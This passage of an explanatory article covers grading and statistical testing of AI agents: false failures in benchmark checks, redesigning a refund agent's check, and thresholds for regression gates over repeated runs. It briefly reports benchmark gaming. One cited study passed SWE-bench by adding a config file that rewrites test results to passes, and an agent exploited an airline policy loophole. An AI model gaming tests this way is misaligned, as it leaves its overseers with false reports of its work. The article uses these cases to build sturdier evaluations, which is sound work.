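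The 17 points apply only to this combination of model and scaffold. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a manually corrected score only for that entry, so the false failures in the other entries remain uncounted. Weaker agents probably have fewer of them. The best score was about 20 percent when the team built the benchmark, and many of the grading errors surfaced only when a stronger agent began solving tasks by correct methods the team had not expected.

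### Prescribed steps and a single end state

Developers often want to check that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order. Anthropic calls this approach too rigid and advises grading what the agent produced instead. Its own sample grader for a refund agent requires three calls. One is an identity check, which a shop may well require for its own sake. Another is `send_confirmation`, which is only one way to tell the customer about the refund, so an agent that gave the same information in the chat would wrongly fail.

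Some WebArena tasks pass only if the browser ends on a particular page. This check works for agents that click through a site, but *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) evaluates Baya, which can get the requested information without opening that page. The check would have failed Baya even when its answer was right, so the evaluators checked the answer itself for those tasks.

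Checking the outcome does not help if the check accepts only one outcome. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one that a reference solution would leave. The booking that Opus 4.5 made through a policy loophole failed because it left a different database. This comparison can't determine whether the airline should accept the booking, because a permitted alternative and a breach of policy both appear as a difference. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize the handwritten scripts that grade agents on desktop and phone tasks as inaccurate when a task has several valid solutions.

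### Details and requirements that the task never states

Tests for coding agents usually come from the programmer who first fixed the bug, and they can depend on choices that only that programmer made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of this problem. OpenAI had already screened the benchmark in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and 500 were kept. The new audit covered 138 of those 500 that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

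The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow: they enforced particular implementation details. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked functions that the task description did not mention. Another 5.1 percent had other flaws.

A narrow test can fail a correct solution, as in a problem from pylint, a tool that analyzes Python code. Users wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, so that a parameter declared as a string would appear as `a : String`. The original programmer put part of the solution in a new function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, but the tests import it. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the tests stop with an import error before checking any behavior.

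In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue they were given and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. Flawed tests are one cause of such failures. The 82 flawed problems found so far make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, but the audit did not cover 362 of the 500 problems. The 59.4 percent figure also isn't a false failure rate, because it counts problems rather than runs, and a narrow test can still pass a correct solution that happens to use the expected name.

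OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found similar flaws there. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents examined those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, which classed 200 as broken (27.4 percent of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the same 286 tasks, and 249 were identified as broken (34.1 percent of the public tasks). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

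Of these flaws, overly strict tests cause false failures, and prompts that omit a requirement or point toward the wrong behavior can too. But the audit also counted tests with low coverage, which let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers identified low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the pipeline flagged it as such for 4.1 percent. The overall figure of 30 percent therefore doesn't show whether the benchmark's scores are too high or too low.

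A grader can also require something different from what the task's instructions state. Even using `>` in the grader where the instructions imply `>=` can cause this mismatch. Some of METR's tasks required a higher score than their instructions stated. According to Anthropic, Claude models lost credit for following those instructions, while models that ignored the stated target scored better.

### Building a check from the requirement

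A developer can avoid most of these errors by starting from the written requirement and adding a condition to the check only if the requirement calls for it. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 110 programming tasks in a game engine, matching 1,032 of its 1,114 tests to the requirement each one checks. Of the 821 submissions that ran and failed at least one test, 819 failed a test matched to a requirement, so the programmer could see what was wrong. The developer should delete any condition that no requirement supports, however natural it looked in the first good run.

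The check should then examine the outcome and any explicit prohibitions. Prohibitions are often easier to check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SLBench* that unsafe behavior tends to be clear-cut and visible, while safe behavior can take many valid forms. Their benchmark tests whether coding agents obey the conditions in skill files, which are reusable sets of instructions. One file requires the agent to delete patients' notes after processing them. The grader first looks for evidence of a prohibited result, such as notes left on the disk, and then for positive evidence that the agent complied. It doesn't treat the absence of an expected phrase as a violation.

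Tolerances should depend on how people will use the number. A common rule accepts an answer a when the correct value is b if

|a − b| ≤ max(ε_abs, ε_rel · |b|)

The relative tolerance ε_rel scales with the answer, and the absolute tolerance ε_abs prevents the margin from vanishing when b is zero. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) uses a relative tolerance of 1 percent for science questions. The same rule would let the refund agent refund $63.40 for a $64 kettle, so the shop needs a tolerance of zero. For a result reported to two decimal places, the natural margin is half a unit in the last place (0.005). "96.12" is just within that margin because it differs from 96.124991 by 0.004991. Tolerances also apply to time. La and colleagues let a game's state settle within a stated time limit, because the exact number of frames varies with frame duration and network delivery.

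When nobody can list all the valid answers, the check can test an *invariant*, a property that all of them share. A travel agent could propose thousands of good itineraries from Lisbon to Oslo, but each must begin in Lisbon, end in Oslo, stay within the budget and leave enough time for every connection. If every run in the acceptable set A(x) has a property, checking for it can't cause a false failure, so a developer can add any number of such checks to catch more bad runs. False failures occur when the developer mistakes a property of some acceptable runs for a property of all of them. For example, a check that the agent looks up the order before reading the policy would pass Monday's run but wrongly fail Tuesday's.

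A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how the results for two related inputs should compare. Testers use such rules when they don't know the right answer for either input. For a program that computes sines, sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). For the refund agent, changing the customer's name should not change the decision, and halving the price of the kettle should halve the refund. Where the policy dictates the result, a failed relation means that at least one of the two runs is wrong, though it doesn't show which. Where the policy allows discretion, as with a goodwill refund, two different decisions may both be allowed. The relation can also hold when both runs are wrong in the same way, so it can only supplement the other conditions.

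Some runs should get neither a pass nor a failure. Chen and colleagues label a run inconclusive if its evidence is missing or ambiguous, and Anthropic advises giving a model that grades runs the option to answer "Unknown". *SLR-Eval* (2026) needs a third verdict because its reference answers are incomplete. Agents in that benchmark criticize software design proposals, and graders compare the agents' points with those of expert reviewers. A point that no expert raised might still be right, so graders leave it unjudged, and it neither gains nor loses credit. Points that contradict the experts lose credit, which discourages agents from listing every objection they can think of.

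In SLBench, the third verdict, "inconclusive", prevented some false failures. The researchers clarified 12 skill files whose conditions agents had broken or might have broken, and ran the agent again. In four cases, the agent now avoided the prohibited action but did not produce all the required evidence, such as an explicit statement that it had only reviewed the code. The grader marked these runs inconclusive. With only two verdicts, it would have had to fail four runs that manual review found substantially improved, or pass them without the required evidence. However, somebody must read the inconclusive runs, and a score that omits them can mislead, so their number belongs next to the score.

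Finally, the developer should test the check on runs whose correct verdict is known. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes. This proves that the task is solvable, but the reference solution would also pass a check that rejects every other solution. For example, the original pylint fix passes the pylint tests. The developer therefore also needs several different valid solutions, preferably from people or models that have not seen the check, and some deliberately broken ones.

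La and colleagues made 567 broken copies of their reference solutions, each with a single fault, and their tests rejected 550 (97 percent). They regard this as an upper bound on how well the tests catch new faults, because they had used the same copies to find and repair weak tests. Two experts also reviewed the tests' verdicts on 195 agent submissions, looking for both wrong passes and wrong failures, and upheld them all. Even if those verdicts were independent, finding no errors in 195 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

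### The refund check before and after

The exact-match check that failed Tuesday's run looks like this in simplified Python. The customer's number is C58.

```python
def check(run):
    return (
        run.tool_calls == [
            "confirm_identity(customer='C58')",
            "look_up_order(order='A173')",
            "read_policy()",
            "refund(order='A173', amount=64.00, reason='cracked base')",
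        ]
        and run.message == "We have approved your refund of $64.00. "
                           "It will arrive within five working days."
    )
```

The new version takes its conditions from the policy and from the two unwritten rules that the shop discovered when it listed what can vary. It counts money in whole cents to avoid rounding errors.

```python
def check(run):
    refunds = run.accepted_refunds    # from the payment provider's records
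    total = sum(r.cents for r in refunds)

    # Prohibited acts
    if any(r.order != "A173" for r in refunds):
        return "fail: refunded another order"
    if total > 6400:
        return "fail: refunded more than the price"
    if run.customer_records_opened - {"C58"}:
        return "fail: opened another customer's record"

    # From here on, a missing record could change the verdict
    if not run.records_complete:
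        return "unjudged: records incomplete"
    if any(not run.identity_confirmed_before(r.time) for r in refunds):
        return "fail: refunded before confirming identity"

    # Outcome
    if total == 0 and run.handed_to_human:
        return "unjudged: policy silent on handing over small refunds"
    if total < 6400:
        return "fail: refund missing or too small"

    # Message: a language model extracts the amount and the latest date
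    told = read_message(run.messages, today=run.date)
    if told.unclear:
        return "unjudged: a person should read the message"
    if told.cents != 6400 or told.date is None:
        return "fail: wrong or missing amount, or no date"
    due = max(r.due for r in refunds)
    if not due <= told.date <= due + 2 * DAY:
        return "fail: wrong date"

    return "pass"
```

The sequence of the conditions matters because a refund to the wrong order is a failure even if half the log is missing, but the developer can't count a missing identity check as a failure without knowing that the log is complete. The shop has to choose the margin on the date, which is two days here. In this example, the agent may promise the money slightly later than the payment provider does, but never earlier. The language model only reads an amount and a date out of free text, and it can mark the message as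 unclear.

Before adopting the new check, the developer tries both versions on a set of invented runs:

| Trial run | Correct verdict | Old check | New check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's run | pass | pass | pass |
| Tuesday's run | pass | fail | pass |
| Agent asks for a photo first, then refunds $64 | pass | fail | pass |
| Two refunds of $32 each | pass | fail | pass |
| Refund of $64 before the identity check | fail | fail | fail |
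| Refund of $640 | fail | fail | fail |
| Refund of $64, but the message says $46 | fail | fail | fail |
| Provider rejects the refund, agent sends Monday's message anyway | fail | pass | fail |
| Agent hands the case to a human without refunding | undecided | fail | unjudged |

The old check wrongly fails three good runs. It also passes a bad one, because it compares calls and words but does not check what happened to the money. Exact matching is sound only if the same calls always have the same effects. If the person responsible for payments objects to the split refund, perhaps because each transfer costs a fee, that objection becomes a new requirement and a new line in the check.

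An agent that refunded every customer in full would pass this check, so the shop also needs tasks where the right outcome is a refusal, such as a request that arrives 60 days after delivery. Anthropic gives the same advice based on its work on web search, where it had to test both questions that call for a search and questions that don't.

### Whether looser checks let bad work through

Loosening a check can let bad runs pass along with good ones. WebArena's `must_include` rule is more forgiving than an exact match, but it doesn't limit what else the answer contains. An answer that listed every plausible total would pass if one of them was right. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists weak string matching among eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks, because an agent can earn full credit by including likely keywords without performing the task.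 Adding a requirement that the agent commit to one answer fixes the rule, so that a run listing five totals fails while "The order came to $64.00" still passes.

Strict checks can also be cheated. SWE-bench's tests were strict enough to reject correct code because of a function's name, yet Wang and colleagues could pass almost all of its tasks without fixing anything. They added a nine-line configuration file that the test program loads automatically and that changes every recorded result to a pass. To prevent this, the benchmark has to keep the agent's files away from the grading process, since stricter tests of the solution would not have helped.

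Narrow tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible to pass. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. *SLR-Eval* reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97 percent by September 2026. If that score covers all 500 problems, the agent failed only about 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of those passes may be good guesses, but a test that depends on an unstated name favors agents that have seen the original fix.

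To measure how much a verdict can depend on a single grading rule, Chen and colleagues graded 16 runs three ways, changing only what the grader did when it found evidence of both a violation and compliance. The share of runs counted as unsafe was 37.5 percent when violations took precedence, 18.8 percent when compliance did, and zero when mixed evidence made a run inconclusive. They defend the strictest rule because the signs of violation were mostly actions, such as running a forbidden command, while the signs of compliance were mostly text or the mere existence of a file. In one run, the agent wrote a suitable changelog but also committed the change, even though the skill file reserved commits for another tool. The looser rule would have missed failures like this one. The sample is small and comes from one model, but the same reasoning applies to the refund agent, where a polite and accurate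 message doesn't make up for a refund to the wrong order.

The most serious evidence against loosening checks comes from METR's *Research Update*, in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the 15 changes METR then reviewed by hand was ready to merge, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that changes that passed the tests would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work.

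METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger study, found a smaller gap. It concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

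These findings show that passing the tests is weak evidence that code is mergeable. They don't show that the tests should be stricter about what they already check. Requiring a function called `get_annotation`, for example, doesn't improve the documentation. A badly documented fix is acceptable if the only requirement is that the bug disappears. But if the requirement is code that a maintainer would merge, the check needs conditions for documentation, formatting and test coverage, and probably a human reviewer for the rest.

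Removing the wrong condition from a check can hide real failures. La and colleagues calculated that dropping the tests that run a complete game session, often with several connected players, would raise scores by 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points and change the ranking of the agents. Those tests check real requirements, such as whether a second player sees the same score as the first, so nearly all of the increase would come from missed failures. Before deleting a condition because many runs fail it, a developer should look for the requirement behind it. The developer should also rerun the deliberately broken solutions after every change to the check.

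Rescoring old runs under alternative rules can also show how much a result depends on the check. Kassis found two errors in the parser and answer keys for a set of bioinformatics tasks. Correcting them changed the measured difference between two versions of an agent from −9.4 to −10.0 percentage points, and stricter parsing rules changed no scores. Readers can therefore trust that the choice of rules did not produce the result, but they have no such assurance for the 16 runs in SLBench.

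## Setting a failure threshold over repeated runs

Even when a check judges every run correctly, it can lead to false alarms if somebody takes one failed run as proof that the agent has become worse. Suppose the shop keeps 40 refund requests as *regression tasks*, which the agent already handles and should continue to handle. Before each release, an automatic gate runs the agent once on every task and blocks the release if any run fails. The agent succeeds on each task with a probability of 95 percent, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds of another. The chance that all 40 pass is

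0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.129

so the gate blocks an agent that nobody has changed about 87 percent of the time.

Each failed run is a real failure that would have given a customer a bad result. The false alarm is concluding that the new version is worse than the old one. That conclusion is usually right for deterministic software, because a working program passes the same test every time. With 40 agent tasks, a gate that blocks a release on any failure keeps false alarms below 5 percent only if the agent succeeds on each task at least 99.87 percent of the time. Anthropic expects regression suites to pass at nearly 100 percent, but even at 99.5 percent per task, the gate would block an unchanged agent 18 percent of the time.

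The shop could tolerate a few failures instead. An unchanged agent fails two of the 40 tasks on average, and it fails six or more only 1.4 percent of the time, so the shop might block a release at six failures. But an agent whose success rate had fallen to 85 percent would fail six tasks on average, and often fewer. The new gate would catch it only 57 percent of the time. A lower threshold catches more bad releases but also blocks more good ones:

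| Rule | Blocks an unchanged agent (95% success) | Blocks a worse agent (85% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 runs, block at 1 or more failures | 87% | over 99% |
| 40 runs, block at 4 or more | 14% | 87% |
| 40 runs, block at 5 or more | 4.8% | 74% |
| 40 runs, block at 6 or more | 1.4% | 57% |
| 120 runs, block at 13 or more | 0.7% | 93% |

Running each task three times, as in the last row, triples the number of runs but improves both figures compared with the six-failure rule. The unchanged agent now averages 6 failures and the worse one 18, and the two distributions overlap much less than they did with 40 runs.

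Similar arithmetic applies within a single run. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long office workflows and counted a task as solved only if every checkpoint passed. They note that an agent with a 95 percent chance of passing each of 12 independent checkpoints would solve only 54 percent of tasks. This strict rule is appropriate if the task requires every checkpoint, but a gate over many runs estimates a rate and can allow some failures.

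### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has a pass@3 of 98 percent and a pass^3 of 42 percent. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

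Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent, such as those that serve customers. Using pass@k also requires that someone can recognize the good attempt and discard the others without harm. A programmer can ask a coding agent for five fixes and keep the one that works. The refund agent's attempts move money, so the shop can't let it try three times and keep the best result.

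For customers who each send one request, the expected share of bad results is 1 minus pass@1. Pass^k also shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 95 percent of the time on each of the 40 tasks, while another always succeeds on 36 and succeeds half the time on the other four. Both average 95 percent, but pass^3 is 86 percent for the first agent and 91 percent for the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who also worked on the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues, argues that failures are easier to manage when they fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. With the second agent, the shop could send the four unreliable types of request to a human.

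To estimate the measures from m runs of a task, c of which succeeded, testers use

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and then average over tasks. If the agent handled the kettle request correctly in nine runs out of ten, the estimate of pass^3 is 84/120, or 70 percent. Simply cubing the observed 90 percent gives 73 percent, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

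The difference between pass@k and pass^k is the share of tasks on which k runs would give mixed results. In the coding experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent, so five runs would give mixed results on 37 percent of tasks. For a stronger agent, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, the share was 27 percent. A developer who lists the tasks that passed last week and failed today can therefore expect a long list even if nothing has changed.

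### Retrying until a run passes

Rerunning an agent test until it passes, as developers do with flaky tests, replaces false alarms with missed problems. An agent that fails 40 percent of the time passes at least once in three tries with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, and the report would then show the task as passed.

If the 40-task gate allows up to three tries per task, it blocks the unchanged agent only 0.5 percent of the time, but it catches the drop from 95 to 85 percent success only 13 percent of the time. Rerunning the whole gate has a similar effect. An agent with 85 percent success passes the six-failure gate 43 percent of the time on the first attempt and 82 percent within three attempts.

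A retry is legitimate if the product itself retries before anything reaches the customer, in which case the whole sequence counts as one run. A retry is also legitimate if an outage ended the run before the agent could finish, as long as the developer identifies outages by a rule written in advance and applies it to passing and failing runs alike. Otherwise every run counts, so two failures followed by a pass are one success in three runs.

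Repeated runs are still necessary when the test sets the temperature to zero. In one configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, setting it to zero lowered the average score from 31.4 to 20.4 percent and left the spread between runs about the same. If customers get the agent at its usual temperature, the gate should use that temperature too.

### The numbers a threshold needs

Before testing, the shop has to choose four numbers. Suppose it requires a success rate of 90 percent and wants to detect a drop of 10 percentage points. It accepts a 5 percent chance of blocking an agent that is still at 90 percent, and a 10 percent chance of passing one that has fallen to 80. These two error probabilities are called α and β, and 1 − β, the chance of detecting the drop, is the *power* of the test. An agent whose true success rate is between 80 and 90 percent may pass or be blocked, and if the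 shop can't accept both outcomes, it has to choose a smaller drop to detect.

These choices determine how many runs the shop needs. To compare the agent with a fixed rate p₀, when the rate to detect is p₁, the usual approximation is

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The z values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for a 5 percent error rate and 1.282 for a 10 percent error rate. With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.80, n is about 101.

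If the requirement is that the new version be no worse than the old one, the shop has to estimate both rates, and each version needs

n = (z_α + z_β)² [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

or about 214 runs. The shop can reuse stored runs of the old version, as Bhardwaj points out in *AgentAssay*, so only the new version needs fresh ones. This assumes that the tools, tasks and machines have stayed the same.

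Small drops take many runs to detect. For a fall from 90 to 85 percent, with the same error probabilities, the shop would need about 362 runs against a fixed rate, or 745 per version in a comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues did a similar calculation for complete passes through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Given the typical spread they observed, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80 percent power takes 9 passes per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Many published comparisons use a single pass, but in the Bjarnason data, single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of ten passes was used.

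Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. This is sound advice, but a suite that small can't reliably detect small effects. With 40 runs and the error probabilities above, the shop could reliably detect a fall from 90 percent only if it was to about 73 percent or lower.

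### Pass, fail and inconclusive

With too few runs, the data may not show whether the agent meets the requirement. Bhardwaj therefore uses three verdicts, based on a confidence interval for the true success rate. If p̂ is the observed rate in n runs, the Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

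Suppose the requirement is 85 percent and the agent succeeds in 90 percent of its runs. The 95 percent confidence interval is 79 to 96 percent after 50 runs and 83 to 94 percent after 100. Both intervals include 85 percent, so neither result is conclusive. After 200 runs, the interval is 85.1 to 93.4 percent, which is entirely above the requirement, so the agent passes.

This rule requires proof that the agent succeeds often enough. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would pass only about a third of the time after 100 runs, and most of the other results would be inconclusive. If the gate also blocked releases with inconclusive results, most of its blocks would be false alarms. Bhardwaj's deployment gate sends inconclusive results to a person, who can order more runs or accept the risk. The shop may prefer to block a routine update to a working agent only on evidence of a drop,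 but demanding proof of success makes more sense for a new agent that will handle money unsupervised.

Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions fails the new one only if the drop is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least as large as the smallest drop the team wants to detect. The second condition is meant to avoid blocking a version over a trivial difference, but it also limits the rule's power. If the team wants to detect a drop of 10 points and the true drop is exactly that, the observed drop will be smaller about half the time by chance. The rule therefore can't fail the new version much more than half the time, however many runs the team does, although Bhardwaj claims a power of 90 percent at these settings. With 214 runs per version, about 40 percent of such drops would be judged inconclusive. A team can avoid this by removing the second condition or by setting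 its threshold well below the drop it wants to detect.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The shop doesn't always need all 101 runs. If the first 20 all succeed, a success rate of 80 percent already looks unlikely. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates a score after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For the refund agent, it works as follows:

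1. The shop chooses the two rates to distinguish, 90 and 80 percent, and the error probabilities, α = 0.05 and β = 0.10.
2. The score starts at zero.
3. After a success, the tester adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118, because a success is slightly more likely from the better agent. After a failure, the tester adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693, because a failure is twice as likely from the worse agent.
4. If the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.25 or below, the agent passes.
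5. If the score rises to ln((1 − β)/α) = 2.89 or above, the agent fails.
6. Otherwise the tester runs the agent again.

One failure counts as much as about six successes. The tester can work out the stopping points in advance:

| Failures so far | Pass once successes reach | Fail if successes number at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 25 | – |
| 2 | 31 | – |
| 5 | 49 | 4 |
| 6 | 55 | 10 |
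| 8 | 67 | 22 |

The test needs about 54 runs on average whether the agent's true rate is 90 percent or 80 percent. (Bhardwaj's worked example with these settings gives 52 and 34 respectively, which don't match the paper's own formulas.) The average is highest, at about 80 runs, when the true rate is near 85 percent, and some tests take far longer. The shop should therefore set a maximum number of runs and treat any test that reaches it as inconclusive.

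The maximum number of runs shouldn't be too low. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario for routine releases, to detect drops of 15 points or more. But if the required rate is 90 percent, the test needs 26 to 28 runs on average for a drop of that size, so a limit of 30 would leave many tests undecided.

The boundaries account for the tester checking the result after every run, which an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval does not. If the tester recalculates an ordinary interval after each run and stops as soon as it gives the desired verdict, the real error rate can be much higher than 5 percent.

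Bhardwaj tested the method as part of AgentAssay, published in March 2026. The experiments covered five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation), took 7,605 runs and cost $227. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, 78 percent fewer than the fixed 100 it was compared with.

But in this comparison every agent passed every run. With no failures, the score falls by the same amount each time and always reaches the boundary after the same number of runs, which is why that number had a standard deviation of zero. The 78 percent is therefore the saving for a perfect agent. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would need about 54 runs under the settings above instead of 101, a saving of 47 percent. That is still worthwhile, and requires only a little extra bookkeeping from the shop.

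### Tests that detect any change in behavior

AgentAssay's best-known result concerns *behavioral fingerprints*, which are lists of 14 numbers that describe a run, including how often the agent used each tool and the run's step count, output length and cost. Hotelling's T² test compares the average fingerprints of two versions of an agent. Since each run yields 14 numbers instead of one pass/fail result, the test can often detect a difference in fewer runs. Bhardwaj reports a power of 86 percent for fingerprints and zero for pass/fail tests.

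The pass/fail tests' zeros are correct, because the success rate was 100 percent throughout and there was no drop to find. The 86 percent is the rate at which fingerprints detected changes in behavior. It doesn't show how well they detect harmful changes, because Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately damaged agents when the paper came out.

A gate that blocked releases on this evidence would make the same mistake as the exact-match test, but with whole versions of the agent. Suppose the shop edits the agent's instructions so that every message begins with "Sorry about the kettle!" or a similar apology. The messages become longer and the average fingerprint shifts, so with enough runs the test will detect the change, even though no customer is worse off. A larger sample makes this false alarm more likely, because the change is real and the test is designed to find it.

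Fingerprints can also miss serious failures. If the new version refunds $640 instead of $64 in one run out of fifty, the average fingerprint may barely change.

Bhardwaj argues for fingerprints because a new version might switch to a slower set of tools while still giving correct answers, and a team would want to know. That is reasonable, but a time limit would test speed directly. Fingerprints, like adherence to a canonical path, are better suited to choosing which runs a person should read.

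AgentAssay also reports a 100 percent saving for its full system, which draws its verdicts from stored records without running the agent again. This works for purposes such as checking old runs against a new rule. But Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version for regressions requires running that version, so a release gate can't save 100 percent.

### Runs that are not independent

The calculations so far assume that runs fail independently, but sometimes several failures have one cause. In a SaaS-Bench task, an agent registered a client in an accounting program as a person instead of a company. That error alone made four later checkpoints fail, for two invoices, a payment and a balance. Runs that share a corrupted database can also fail together, and the gate counts six such failures as unrelated.

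Dependence between runs can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. Bhardwaj warns that some model providers return stored responses to identical requests, so 20 successes may be one answer returned 20 times. The provider may also update the model halfway through a test, in which case the result combines runs from two different agents.

An agent that keeps memories between runs can change from week to week without an announced update, as Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Resetting its memory before each run makes the runs comparable, but if the deployed agent keeps its memory, the shop also needs tests that start with a realistic history.

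Running each of 40 tasks three times gives 120 results, but these provide less information about customers' requests in general than results from 120 different tasks would. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls success on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and success on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. It uses these terms in *New Report*, which introduces its February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation.

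With n tasks and k runs of each, the standard error of generalized accuracy, meaning its typical error due to chance, is

√(B/n + W/(nk))

where B is the variance of the true success rate between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Take the agent that always succeeds on 36 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other four. With B = 0.0225 and W = 0.025, one run per task gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Three runs per task reduce it to 2.8 points, but no number of further runs can bring it below 2.4. Only more tasks can do that.

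For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the variation between tasks (B) drops out, and the standard error falls from 2.5 points with one run per task to 1.4 with three. A regression gate can usually rely on this smaller error because both versions attempt the same tasks. A claim that the agent handles 95 percent of customers' requests correctly requires the larger error, which includes B, and the tasks have to resemble the requests customers send.

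To separate the two kinds of variance, NIST recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. NIST applied them to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. A group of the AI models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Success varied more from question to question in the table set than in the fallacy set, but results on each table question were more consistent. Mixed models require more assumptions than a simple average, though some can be checked against the data.

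Official guidance leaves the threshold to the evaluator. Princeton University researchers say a NIST draft on automated benchmarks, open for comment until March 2026, treats the number of runs per task mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task. Five runs reveal a lot about consistency across a whole suite but little about any one task, because five successes out of five are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, also advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget. It does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results.

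### Many tests at once

The shop might want to test each of its 40 tasks separately for a drop. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent. This is the same calculation as for the original gate, so the shop still has its original false alarm problem, even after many more runs.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to prevent this. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The tester sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Every task before that point counts as a detected drop. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 40 tests to at most 5 percent, but detecting a drop on any one task requires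 stronger evidence. To detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent on one task at the strictest threshold, the shop would need about 463 runs per version instead of 214.

Pooling all the tasks takes far fewer runs but can miss a complete failure on one of them. If the agent starts failing every request about a gift card but still succeeds 95 percent of the time on the other 39 tasks, the six-failure gate blocks it only 4 percent of the time. The shop can address this by having the 120-run gate also block a release if any task fails all three of its runs. An unchanged agent triggers this rule 0.5 percent of the time, and an agent that always fails one of the tasks triggers it every time.

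This added rule blocks exactly the same releases as allowing three tries per task. On its own, it misses most general declines, but the count of 13 failures catches those. Together, the two rules block an unchanged agent at most 1.2 percent of the time, or about three times a year if the shop releases a version every working day. In code, with each verdict shortened to its first word:

```python
def gate(results):    # for each task, a list of its three verdicts
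    tasks = list(results.values())
    failed = sum(t.count("fail") for t in tasks)
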